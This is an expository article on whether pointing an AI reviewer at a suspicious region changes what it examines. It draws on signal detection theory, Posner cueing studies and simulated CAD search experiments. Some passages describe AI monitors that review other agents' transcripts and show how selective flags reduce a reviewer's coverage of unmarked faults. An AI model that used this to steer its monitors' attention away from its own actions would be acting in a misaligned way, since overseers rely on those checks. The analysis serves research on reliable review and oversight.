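# Does pointing an AI reviewer at suspicious regions change what it examines?

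## What redirecting a reviewer means and how it can be measured

An AI reviewer is a model asked to find faults in a piece of work, such as a code change, a mathematical proof, a medical image or a written report. The request often includes a pointer to a suspicious region. For example, a programmer mentions a function that worries them, a scanning tool flags a line of code, or another model passes on a passage that looked odd. The pointer may change what the reviewer examines, or it may change only the verdict and explanation.

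Suppose a scanner flags line 212 of a 400-line code change, and a model reviewing the change rejects it and discusses line 212 in its explanation. The flag may have led the model to examine line 212 more closely and find a real error. It may have led the model to examine the other 399 lines less closely and miss a second error on line 350. The model may have examined the code much as it would have without the flag, but taken the flag as a sign of trouble and become more likely to call the change faulty. Or the flag may have changed only the explanation, and the model would have rejected the change anyway. These effects can occur together, and reading one review isn't enough to tell them apart.

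A hint can concern a location or a verdict. A location hint gives a place without naming a problem, such as a highlighted line, a box on an X-ray, or the words "look at step 7". A verdict hint indicates whether anything is wrong but not where, such as "a scan found a problem in this change" or "all the tests pass". Real hints often mix the two. Few people highlight a line at random, so a reviewer can reasonably take even a bare highlight as weak evidence of a fault somewhere. A location hint can therefore change the verdict without making the reviewer examine the highlighted line more closely, so a changed verdict does little to show that the reviewer examined anything differently.

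Examination here means the processing that a region of the work receives. Researchers have to infer it from a person's gaze, the files a program opens, experiments that interfere with a model's internal states, or the faults the reviewer finds. The report consists of the reviewer's verdict, its explanation and any account it gives of where it looked.

### Where reviewers meet hints today

Radiology has the longest experience with location hints. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible abnormalities on a medical image, such as a cluster of tiny calcium deposits on a mammogram. The radiologist either reads the image with the marks in view or reads it first without them and then again with them. The US FDA's guidance on testing this software, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), lists factors that may affect the clinician's performance: when the marks appear, their size and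 shape, how close they are to the abnormality, how many there are, and whether the clinician knows which abnormalities the software is designed to mark. Separate rules cover software for diagnosis and for triage. Triage software sorts whole cases by urgency, so it works more like a verdict hint.

AI reviewers have become routine in software. They usually review pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or decline. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, its AI reviewer now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and more than 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. AI also writes much of the code under review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written pull requests that had received at least one AI review. The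 quarterly number rose from under a hundred at the start of 2025 to around 80,000 by the third quarter.

Often no human reviews the code that an AI reviewer examines. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, and humans alone reviewed 10%. So for a little under a quarter of all these pull requests, the only review on record is by AI.

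A monitor is an AI reviewer that reads the actions or reasoning of another AI system and flags suspicious behaviour. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use monitors on the agents that do their internal work. The monitor reads transcripts after the fact, and human reviewers judge whatever it flags. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's system covered tens of millions of coding transcripts in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. In a pipeline like this, a flag from one stage also serves as a hint about where the next reader should start.

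### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 faulty changes and 100 sound ones. It rejects 80 of the faulty changes (hits) and 10 of the sound ones (false alarms). Then someone adds a warning to its instructions, and it rejects 90 of the faulty changes and 20 of the sound ones. It now catches more faults, but it may be no better at telling faulty code from sound code.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates these possibilities. It treats each item as producing some amount of evidence that a fault is present. Faulty items produce more on average, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The reviewer raises an alarm whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the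 threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Before the warning, the reviewer's numbers are:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 and c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = +0.22

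After it, with 90% hits and 20% false alarms, they are:

d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12 and c = −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22

Sensitivity is unchanged. The reviewer went from a slight bias against flagging changes (positive c) to a slight bias toward flagging them (negative c), and the ten extra hits came with ten extra false alarms. Had it reached 90% hits while keeping false alarms at 10%, d′ would have risen to 2.56, a gain in its ability to tell the two kinds of change apart.

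Whether the shift is welcome depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 50 changes in 1,000 are faulty, the setting that rejects fewer changes catches 40 of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 95 sound ones, while the setting that rejects more catches 45 and wrongly rejects 190.

Psychologists compute the same two quantities for people, so human and machine reviewers can be given the same test. The theory's central assumption is that pushing an observer towards one answer changes the criterion but not sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this in language models, partly by telling them what share of the texts before them came from an AI. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move, while d′ shifted reliably in only three.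 So the assumption holds approximately, and a stated base rate, which is similar to a verdict hint, mostly affects the criterion. Models differ in how much they use the stated rate. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, moved only 6–51% as far as full use of it would imply.

Accuracy alone does not show which kind of error a model tends to make. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two small models deciding whether a request needs a software tool. Their balanced accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely calls the tool even when it should, while the other calls it for most requests, including many that do not need it.

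*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in reviewing itself. Five language models audited restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The researchers varied the account of the checking that came with each recommendation, from nothing to a long list of steps supposedly carried out. When the evidence did not name the restaurant it concerned, the longest account lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 because the models flagged more good recommendations. False alarms rose from 39% to 60% as the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The models still caught almost every bad recommendation, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, so their ability to tell good recommendations from bad had not declined.

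The simple formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for faulty and sound items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory without this assumption. If the evidence from faulty items were a quarter more spread out, the reviewer above could go from 80% hits and 10% false alarms to about 88% and 20% just by lowering its threshold. The simple formula would then show d′ falling from 2.12 to 2.04 even though the reviewer's discernment had not changed, so small changes in d′ are weak evidence that discernment has changed.

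Rates of 0% and 100% cause a different problem, because z is infinite there. Researchers usually add half a case to the count of alarms and one case to the total. A rate of 50 out of 50 then becomes 99.0%, and 500 out of 500 becomes 99.9%, so d′ for a reviewer near the ceiling depends partly on how many items the experimenter used. Chen and colleagues' reviewers were near that ceiling, so their flat d′ is less informative than the rise in their false alarms.

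The criterion also reflects every bias in the answer, including a bias towards a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed the wording of their questions so that "No" meant "go ahead". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a bias towards the word "No" explained most of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after the researchers separated out this bias. An experimenter who only asks "Is this change faulty?" cannot distinguish caution from a bias towards one word.

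### What "looking" means for a model

Human eyes resolve fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a radiologist who never looks directly at a corner of an image sees that corner poorly. An eye tracker can record which areas were missed in this way. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of three radiologists as they read chest X-rays with software-drawn boxes.

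Nothing quite like this happens in a language model that has the whole code change in its input. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, an attention step brings information from other tokens into each token's list, and a feed-forward step runs the same small network on each list separately. Line 212 and line 350 go through the same layers, with the same arithmetic per token, whether or not anyone has flagged them.

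What can vary is how the attention step combines information. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The model compares one position's query with the keys of the positions available to it, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The softmax function produces the weights, and dₖ is the length of the keys. An attention weight sets how much one token draws on another at a given point in the network. A network has a great many of these weights because each layer runs several attention "heads" in parallel. The original design had two stacks of six layers each, with eight heads in every attention layer.

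Because attention weights add up to one, raising one token's weight lowers the others, though sometimes only slightly. If a position draws equally on 400 earlier tokens, each has a weight of 0.25%. If a flag raises one token's score by 3, that token's weight rises to about 4.8% and the others fall to about 0.24%. If the flag raises the score by 6, the token's weight rises to about half of the total and the other weights fall by about half. So a hint could in principle greatly reduce the influence of the unmarked code or leave it almost unchanged, and the architecture alone does not determine which. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights show what a model uses.

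The order of the input matters too. Most current language models keep only the text-generating half of the original design, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A flag placed before the code can therefore influence how the model represents every line, while a flag placed after the code can only change what the model takes from those representations as it composes its answer. "Redirecting the examination" covers both processes, and an experiment that always puts the flag last can't capture the first.

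Coverage is the share of the item that the reviewer inspected. When a model has all 400 lines in its input, literal coverage is always 100%, so the figure is useless.

Measuring what a reviewer examines becomes useful once the reviewer is an agent, a model that works in steps and chooses which files to open. GitHub's reviewer now explores the repository this way. Code that an agent never opens never enters its input, so an agent can fail to look at code in nearly the same sense that a person can. *ContextBench* (2026) shows how to measure this. It contains 1,136 programming problems for which experts marked the code that a developer would need to see. Its software logs each file and line range that an agent opens and compares them with the experts' selection. Agents built on different models searched very differently. GPT-5 took about six steps per problem and read about 119 lines at each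 step, while Devstral 2 took 22 steps and read about 12 lines at each. These agents were repairing code rather than reviewing it, but the same log would work for a reviewer.

The files an agent opens are only an upper bound on what it examines. *ContextBench* also found that agents often opened the right code and then failed to use it. Before the final fix, every model dropped some of the code it had retrieved, with losses ranging from 0.18 for GPT-5 to 0.44 for Devstral 2.

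A small pilot suggests that an agent's starting point changes its search. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) gave agents some initial files for 45 problems. Agents that started from files chosen by a search tool explored less afterwards and identified the needed files more accurately than agents that started from random irrelevant files. For a reviewer, exploring less saves effort if the hint is right and complete, but it lowers coverage if there is a second fault elsewhere.

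### Four measurements

The same four measurements apply to every case, human or machine, though few studies report all of them.

1. **Where the reviewer looked.** For people this means gaze, and for agents the log of what they opened, from which coverage follows. For a model that reads everything at once, it takes experiments on the model's internal states.

2. **Detection of marked and unmarked faults.** Marked faults are the ones a location hint points to, and unmarked faults are those elsewhere in the same item. The detection rate is the percentage of each that the reviewer finds. Measuring it requires work whose faults the experimenter already knows, usually because someone planted them. Companies test monitors on the same principle, with made-up transcripts of misbehaviour, and GovAI points out that the results mean something only if the fakes resemble real attacks. It also matters that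 the reviewer finds the actual fault and does not reject the item for some other reason. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that 98% of their hits named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

3. **The criterion.** This requires sound items as well as faulty ones, since false alarms can only occur on sound items. Some of them should carry a mark on a harmless line.

4. **The report.** This covers the verdict, the explanation, and what the reviewer says about where it looked. It counts as evidence about examination only where one of the other measurements backs it up, because self-reports can be wrong.

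An invented example shows why the second and third measurements have to be used together. Without hints, a reviewer finds 70% of faults and wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes. The experimenter then adds hints that mark half of the faults, as well as harmless lines in the sound changes.

| | No hints | Hints redirect examination | Hints only lower the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the hints mark | 70% | 85% | 85% |
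| Faults the hints miss | 70% | 55% | 85% |
| Sound changes rejected | 10% | 10% | 22% |

A study that counted only marked faults would find the same improvement, from 70% to 85%, in both cases. Telling them apart requires counting unmarked faults too. If the hints redirect examination, the reviewer finds no more faults in total than it did without them, and it finds fewer of the unmarked ones. This is over-reliance, meaning that the reviewer makes more errors when a hint is wrong or missing than it would make with no hints. If the hints only lower the criterion, d′ stays at about 1.8 and the reviewer wrongly flags more sound code.

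Mixed cases are harder to identify. For example, a reviewer may demand less evidence only at the marked line. It would then find more marked faults and the same number of unmarked ones, just as it would if it had examined the marked line more closely. The marks on harmless lines are meant to distinguish these two explanations, because a reviewer that demands less evidence at marked lines will also start to reject sound changes and blame the marked line.

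## Spatial cueing experiments and the dispute over what a cue changes

Psychologists have studied location hints in people for decades, using displays much simpler than a code change or an X-ray. In a spatial cueing experiment, a cue indicates where a target will probably appear, and the experimenter compares responses to targets there with responses to targets elsewhere. The best-known version is the Posner task. Posner (1980) used it to trace how attention moves across the visual field while the eyes stay still. One trial runs as follows:

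1. The observer looks at a mark in the centre of a screen and keeps looking at it.
2. A cue appears, such as an arrow pointing left or right.
3. There is a delay, typically of a second or less.
4. A target, such as a letter or a small light, appears on the left or the right.
5. The observer presses a key as soon as they notice it. The key is the same for both sides, so the arrow can't prepare a particular finger.

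On a valid trial, the target appears where the cue pointed, and on an invalid trial, it appears elsewhere. Usually about 80% of arrows are valid, so following them usually helps. On a neutral trial, a plus sign replaces the arrow and does not indicate a side. Some trials have no target, which discourages people from pressing the key early. A valid trial is like a review in which the hint marks the fault, and an invalid trial is like one in which the only fault is unmarked.

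In one of the experiments that Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, report, 12 volunteers responded to letters on either side of the centre. They took 249 milliseconds on average after a valid arrow, 266 after a plus sign and 297 after an invalid arrow. The neutral trials make it possible to separate help from harm:

benefit = neutral − valid = 266 − 249 = 17 ms

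cost = invalid − neutral = 297 − 266 = 31 ms

Nearly two thirds of the 48-millisecond gap between valid and invalid trials arose because wrong arrows slowed responses. The gap is easy to reproduce. *Neural correlates of the deployment of spatial attention* (2025) found that 39 people responded 51 milliseconds faster, and 3% more accurately, to targets at the cued location than at the uncued one.

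Posner (2014) argues in *Orienting of attention* that a target in an otherwise empty display attracts attention by itself, so an accurate advance cue helps little. A misleading cue hurts more because attention that has settled on the wrong place has to disengage before it can move.

Two other results show limits on what a cue can do. On some trials the volunteers also saw which letter to expect. They responded in 267 milliseconds when this information was right and 270 when it was wrong, so knowing what would appear made almost no difference to how fast they noticed it. In another experiment, people benefited only if they got a new cue on every trial. When they learned only at the start of a block which of four lights would come on most often, they were slower for the unlikely lights but no faster for the likely one. Posner and colleagues suspect that people do not stay prepared without a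 reminder, though they could not explain why people still slowed down for the unlikely lights.

### Attention without eye movements

Attention in these experiments shifts covertly, without eye movement, so a gaze record can miss a change in what a person examines. When Posner's group recorded eye position in an earlier version of the task, the eyes moved by more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and those trials did not alter the result. Posner, Cohen and Rafal (1982), in *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, studied people with a degenerative brain disease that had abolished their voluntary vertical eye movements. The patients still responded faster to targets at a cued place above or below the centre, although this advantage took longer to develop in the vertical direction.

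A central cue, such as an arrow in the middle of the screen, is one the observer has to interpret. A peripheral cue is an event at the cued location, such as a box that briefly brightens. Peripheral cues attract attention even when the target is more likely to appear elsewhere. In one condition of the 1982 study, the target appeared on the brightened side only 20% of the time. People still responded faster to targets on that side at first, but by about 300 milliseconds after the cue they had moved their attention to the more likely side.

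Peripheral cues also have a delayed, opposite effect. After attention has left the brightened place, people are slower to detect a target there than at other places equally far from the centre. Psychologists call this inhibition of return. Posner, Cohen and Rafal found no such effect after central cues, and they suggest that the inhibition may keep people from committing too much to one place. The two kinds of cue also differ in timing. According to *Frequency-dependent modulation of foveal contrast sensitivity by fine-scale exogenously triggered attention* (2026), voluntary attention takes roughly 200–300 milliseconds to arrive but can then stay, while reflexive attention arrives faster and soon fades.

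### Three accounts of the same effect

People respond faster at a cued place, but this does not show that they see better there. Psychologists have argued since the late 1970s about what the cue changes.

Posner favoured the perception account, in which attention improves the visual system's signal from the cued place, weakens its signal from other places, or does both.

On the criterion account, the signal is the same everywhere, but the observer requires less evidence at the cued location. This makes sense if most targets appear there, and it speeds up responses because less evidence takes less time to accumulate. *Computational models of the Posner simple and choice reaction time tasks* (2015) adopts this account in a Bayesian model where the cue sets the prior probability of a target at each location. A higher prior at the cued location can account for the difference between valid and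 invalid trials.

In the uncertainty-reduction account, the cue also leaves the signal unchanged, but it tells the observer which places to ignore. Suppose a target has a d′ of 2 wherever it appears, and the observer reports a target whenever the evidence from any watched place passes a threshold. An observer who watches one place and accepts false alarms on 10% of empty trials will detect 76% of targets. Watching four places gives random noise four chances to pass the threshold. To keep false alarms at 10%, an observer watching four places has to raise the threshold at each one, and then detects only 56% of targets. The usual formula gives a d′ of 2.0 for the first observer and 1.4 for the second, even though the target is equally clear to both.

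A higher d′ on valid trials counts against the criterion account but does not by itself establish better perception. Trials with the target at an uncued location are more informative, especially if the experimenter then tells the observer that only that location matters.

| Account | Signal from an uncued place | Why people miss targets there | Sensitivity there once the observer knows it is the only place to judge |
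|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Weaker | The evidence is poor | Still reduced |
| Criterion | Unchanged | They demand more evidence | Unchanged |
| Uncertainty reduction | Unchanged | They ignore the evidence or give it little weight | Recovers |

### Designs that separate the accounts

A task with a single response key is a poor test of what a cue changes, because a person who needs less evidence will press sooner. *Covert Exogenous Cross-Modality Orienting between Audition and Vision* describes the usual remedy, which is to have people make a choice whose correct answer the cue does not indicate. If people respond faster at the cued place because they need less evidence, they should also make more errors there.

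Posner and colleagues ran both versions. In a pilot, people pressed a key if they saw a digit and did nothing if they saw a letter. They responded very quickly at the cued place but also pressed for many letters there. When the experimenters added a second key for letters, people still responded faster after valid cues, and the error rate was about the same at every place. The pilot has the same form as a review in which the reviewer can only raise an alarm or stay silent, and it produced the false alarms at cued places that the criterion account predicts.

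Posner and colleagues also argued that if people can set a criterion for each place, they should be able to prepare for two places at once. They told observers the most likely position and the second most likely. The second position had a 16-millisecond advantage over an unlikely position when the two likely positions were adjacent, but only a 5-millisecond advantage when they were apart. This looks more like a single spotlight than a set of adjustable criteria, although the contrast was statistically reliable in only one of the three experiments.

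Bashinski and Bacharach reported in 1980 that a cue raised d′ and left the criterion unchanged. Müller and Findlay objected in 1987 that the calculation favoured the cued place. With a corrected calculation, they found that the cue only made the criterion for detecting faint lights more lenient. Measuring d′ directly was difficult because, when someone reports a light that was not there, the experimenter does not know where they thought they saw it, and so cannot work out a false-alarm rate for each place.

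Hawkins, Hillyard and colleagues (1990), in *Visual Attention Modulates Signal Detectability*, avoided this problem by asking about one place at a time. Four boxes surrounded the centre of the screen. After a cue, a faint dot flashed in one box or in none, and patterned masks then covered all four. Half a second later an arrow pointed to one box, and the observer reported whether the dot had been there. The arrow usually pointed to the cued box, which gave observers a reason to attend to that box. But whichever box the arrow indicated, the dot had appeared there on half of the trials and in no box on the other half.

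With central cues, and eye recordings to rule out eye movements, sensitivity (d′) was 0.93 at the cued box, 0.69 after a neutral cue and 0.46 at an uncued box. The criterion did not change reliably. Only four people took part, but pooling their data with those of six people from a similar experiment gave a reliable benefit at the cued box and a reliable cost at uncued boxes. These results are hard to explain by a change in criterion alone.

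In the same series, peripheral cues lowered sensitivity at uncued boxes but did not raise it at the cued box, compared with neutral trials in which all four boxes brightened. They also made people more willing to report a dot at the cued box. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes have mistaken the flash of the cue for the dot.

Another possibility is that observers see all four boxes equally well but rehearse the cued one in memory during the half-second wait. Luck, Hillyard and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of Spatial Cuing on Luminance Detectability*, tested this by showing the arrow with the masks, or 50 or 500 milliseconds later. The cue had about the same effect at all three delays, so a difference in rehearsal cannot explain it.

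The next experiment by Luck and colleagues bears on uncertainty reduction. In one condition, a single mask replaced the four masks and the arrow. It appeared only at the box to be judged, so observers knew immediately which box mattered and had no masks elsewhere to confuse with a target. If they had been discarding good evidence from uncued boxes, the single mask should have helped them recover it. Yet sensitivity, scored from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.818 at the cued box to 0.609 at an uncued one. This drop of 0.21 was the same as with four masks.

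*The Role of Stimulus Uncertainty and Curiosity in Attention Control* describes an experiment by Shiu and Pashler that got the opposite result. They asked people to identify a digit at one of four places and found a cueing effect only when masks appeared at all four. They concluded that the cue reduces noise in the decision and does not strengthen the signal. The results may differ because Shiu and Pashler's observers had to identify a digit, whereas Luck and colleagues' had to detect a faint dot, but neither experiment settles whether that is the reason.

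Reduced uncertainty can also predict the size of the effect about right. *Distinct mechanisms subserve location- and object-based visual attention* calculates that a person watching three places instead of one should need 2.5 decibels more contrast to see a target, and the measured difference was 2.2 decibels. Reduced uncertainty explains another finding from the same experiment less well. Performance at an uncued place depended on whether it lay on the same object as the cue, even though the number of places to watch was the same either way. Reduced uncertainty probably explains a good part of the benefit in some displays, particularly those with many places to confuse, but it does not explain all the results.

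### Early brain responses

Scalp electrodes can show whether a cue affects processing before a person has probably made a decision. After a visual event, the average recording contains a positive wave at about 100 milliseconds, called P1, and a negative wave at about 150 milliseconds or a little later, called N1. Both come largely from visual brain areas and occur even when the person has no task.

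Luck and colleagues recorded these waves from 15 people in a version of the single-mask experiment with central cues. Sensitivity was 0.770 on valid trials, 0.730 on neutral trials and 0.685 on invalid trials, and criterion did not change reliably. Compared with neutral trials, P1 was smaller on invalid trials but no larger on valid ones. N1 at the back of the head was larger on valid trials but no smaller on invalid ones. The drop in sensitivity on invalid trials and the gain on valid trials may therefore come from separate mechanisms, one that suppresses the signal from other places and one that strengthens the signal from the cued place.

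The differences began 60–100 milliseconds after the mask appeared, which is hard to reconcile with an effect confined to the final decision. But the dots were too faint to produce a measurable wave, so the recordings show the response to the mask. Luck and colleagues accept that the changes in the waves might not have caused the changes in detection. They also point out that a decision stage could produce similar sensitivity scores if it gave more weight to the cued place and then added its own noise. This account differs from the perception account mainly in where the weighting happens.

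### Does attention change how things look?

If attention strengthens the signal from a location, objects there might look different. Marisa Carrasco's group tested this by cueing one of two striped patches and asking people to report the orientation of whichever had the higher contrast. People chose a patch more often when the cue had appeared beside it, as if the cue had raised its contrast. The group concluded that attention changes appearance.

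Critics replied that people might prefer the cued side when two patches look alike. *Attentional Effects on Phenomenological Appearance* describes two controls in the original study. One used a longer interval between the cue and the patches, because this kind of attention fades quickly, and the effect disappeared. In the other, people had to choose the patch with the *lower* contrast. If they merely preferred the cued side, they should still have chosen it, but they chose it less often, as expected if the cue made that patch look higher in contrast. Schneider and Komlos reported in 2008 that the effect vanished when people judged whether the patches were equal, and Carrasco's group answered that such judgements are a less sensitive test.

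Zhang, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance*, told people whether to report the higher or the lower contrast only after the patches had disappeared, so people could not prepare to favour one side. With attention, a faint patch looked stronger (an apparent contrast of about 27%, against 22% without it), but a strong patch looked weaker (52% against 60%). A constant preference for the cued side cannot produce shifts in opposite directions.

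A similar argument comes from an experiment by Carrasco, described in Posner (2014), in which people had to pick out a region of texture from its background. Attention improved their performance away from the centre of gaze, where vision is coarse, but worsened it at the centre, where vision was already finer than the task required. An increase in visual resolution would make performance worse at the centre, but a lower criterion or less uncertainty would not be expected to.

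A computer model can also reproduce the basic contrast effect. In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (2026), a neural network compared test patches with a standard whose contrast was 0.10. The network chose the test patch half the time when its contrast was 0.09 if the cue was at that patch, and 0.11 if the cue was at the standard. As with people, the choices alone do not show whether the cue changed the representation of the patch or only the comparison.

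### Sensitivity and criterion can both change

The experiments that isolate sensitivity make a change of criterion pointless, but outside the laboratory a marked place usually is more likely to contain something. Banerjee, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable*, used cues that were informative in this way. Thirty people watched four striped patches, one of which might change its orientation, and pressed one of five buttons to report where the change was or that there had been none. Changes occurred at the cued patch 67% of the time, at the diagonally opposite patch 17% of the time, and at each of the other two 8% of the time. The researchers estimated sensitivity and criterion separately for each patch, using a version of signal detection theory built for several locations.

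The cue changed both sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity was highest at the cued patch and did not differ reliably among the other three, which fits the idea of a spotlight. The criterion followed the odds more closely, with people demanding the least evidence at the cued patch, more at the opposite one and the most at the two least likely patches. People could therefore favour a second place that was not next to the cued one, contrary to what Posner and colleagues had inferred from reaction times. The people whose sensitivity rose most were not the ones whose criterion shifted most, so one change cannot be used to infer the other.

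Ten of the participants also did the task with a change equally likely at all four patches. Compared with that baseline, the cue clearly raised sensitivity at the cued patch, but the loss elsewhere was only marginally significant. The criterion clearly fell at the cued patch and rose at the others. In this task, then, people missed changes at uncued patches largely because they demanded more evidence there, whereas the observers in Luck and colleagues' experiments had poorer evidence.

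Reaction times were also more closely related to the criterion than to sensitivity. People responded faster at places where they demanded less evidence (a correlation of −0.29), while the correlation with sensitivity (−0.17) was not statistically reliable. Reaction time, which Posner used to show the cueing effect, is therefore one of the less suitable measures for finding out what the cue changed.

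## Simulated detection marks and the targets they miss

In a cueing experiment, people watch a few places for a target that appears briefly. Someone searching an X-ray for a tumour, by contrast, has many places to check, can keep looking at the image, and decides when to stop. A mark on the image could change both where they look first and how much of the rest they examine. Psychologists have studied this with simulated computer-aided detection (CAD) systems, which let them choose which targets the software misses.

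Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, ran two experiments in which 47 untrained observers looked for a letter T among Ls on a background of visual noise. Half of the images contained a T. Some observers searched without help, while others saw marks from a mock CAD system. It marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, so a mark was a useful but fallible hint. An eye tracker recorded where the observers looked.

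In experiment 1, the letters were hard to find in the noise. Observers with CAD found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. Those who searched without CAD found 81%.

The last figure, for unaided search, is essential because the first two can't show whether the marks reduced detection of unmarked targets. Compared with unaided search, the marks raised detection by 16 percentage points where they were right and lowered it by 25 points where the software had missed the target. This suggests that the marks redirected the search, since a lower criterion alone would have raised detection in both cases.

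Overall, observers still found slightly more targets with the marks than without them. Out of 100 targets, the software marks 75, and observers find about 73 of those. They find 14 of the 25 unmarked targets, but would have found about 20 of them without CAD. In total, they find 87 targets with CAD and 81 without it. If the detection rates stayed the same whatever the quality of the software, the marks would increase the total only if the software marked more than about 61% of targets.

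Sensitivity barely changed, from a d′ of 2.20 without CAD to 2.26 with it. Since observers found more targets overall, the extra finds probably came with extra false alarms. The marks made some targets very easy to find and others much harder, but a reader who saw only d′ would conclude that they made little difference.

The gaze records fit the detection rates. Observers first looked at a marked target after 530 milliseconds on average, and at an unmarked one after 1,918 milliseconds. Observers are more likely to miss a target that takes them longer to reach, because they may stop searching before they look at it.

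### When finding the target is not the problem

Experiment 2 reversed the difficulty by making the letters easy to find but Ts hard to tell from Ls. This time the marks did not reliably reduce detection of unmarked targets, but they had no reliable benefit either.

This is probably because a location hint matters most when the observer does not know where to look. In experiment 1, someone who followed the marks could overlook a faint letter elsewhere. In experiment 2, every letter was plainly visible, so an observer could check each one with or without a mark. The mark could only help by suggesting what the letter was, and observers still had to judge that for themselves.

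*Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) supports this explanation with an experiment in which the marks gave no information about which item was the target. Twenty students viewed displays of 24 Ts and Ls on a noisy background. In half of the displays, a yellow square surrounded every letter. The squares reduced misses, but only for the faintest targets. With squares, the students' eyes landed closer to these targets, and in most of the remaining misses they had looked near the target but failed to recognise it. Li and colleagues conclude that the squares worked mainly by directing people's gaze to places they would otherwise have skipped. In their earlier work, however, neither a yellow dot that highlighted random positions nor a window that moved across the display in a spiral improved the search.

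So a mark can help people find a faint target without making them neglect others, at least when every possible target is marked. The loss in experiment 1 arose because the marks were selective, which gave people a reason to look at some places before others.

### Coverage and the fixed budget

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe also measured coverage. An eye tracker records only where the gaze rests, so the experimenter has to assume how far from that point a person can notice a target. Experimenters usually draw a circle around each resting point and count the area inside the circles as covered.

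Coverage was lower with CAD in both experiments, but in experiment 1 the difference disappeared when the researchers assumed a wider field of view. A wider field counts more of the image as inspected for everyone, which leaves less room for a difference between the groups. Nobody knows the right size, and it probably varies with how faint the target is.

The coverage figures are therefore weaker evidence than the detection rates. In experiment 2, coverage fell without a reliable drop in detection of unmarked targets. That makes sense if the letters were easy to see from a distance, since observers could then skip empty parts of the image without missing any targets. Lower coverage is only harmful if the skipped part contained something the observer could not have noticed from where they were looking.

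Total search time did not change. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe explain this by proposing that people give each image a roughly fixed amount of time, so time spent on the marks leaves less for everything else. Suppose an observer allows six seconds for an image with 12 letters, or half a second per letter. If two letters carry marks and the observer spends a full second on each, the remaining four seconds are enough for only eight of the other ten letters.

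On this account, false marks do harm even when the observer correctly rejects them, because checking them takes time. It also implies that this harm can occur even if the observer doesn't trust the software too much or notice that they are searching the rest less carefully.

### Early quitting

A mark could also make people stop sooner, which would reduce the budget itself. Psychologists call this early quitting, and it leads people to miss more targets. Moher (2020) found that an eye-catching object could cause it even when the object was irrelevant. People looked for an upright blue bar among tilted ones, and sometimes a large red bar appeared as well. When the red bar appeared, they gave up sooner if there was no target and missed the target more often if there was one.

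CAD marks are eye-catching too, but they are also informative. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested whether marks have the same effect and whether it depends on how good the marks are. They analysed data from 163 people, nearly all of whom took part online. Each image showed 12 letters in noise designed to resemble breast tissue. One third of the images contained a single T, and the rest contained only Ls. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three groups:

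- **No marks.** No circle ever appeared.
- **Marks usually right.** Every image with a target had one red circle. It surrounded the target 75% of the time, a figure chosen to resemble published results for real CAD, and an L the other 25% of the time.
- **Marks usually wrong.** The circle surrounded the target 25% of the time and an L the other 75%.

In both groups that saw marks, half of the images without a target also had a circle around an L. The researchers told people that a circle would sometimes surround the target, but not how often. After a practice session, people received no feedback on their answers.

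Besides comparing marked, unmarked and no-mark conditions, the design presents the same wrong mark to two groups with different reasons to trust it.

| | Marked targets found | Unmarked targets found | Found by people with no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, experiment 1 (75% of targets marked) | 97% | 56% | 81% |
| Moher and colleagues, marks usually right (75% marked) | 89% | 42% | 63% |
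| Moher and colleagues, marks usually wrong (25% marked) | 84% | 62% | 63% |

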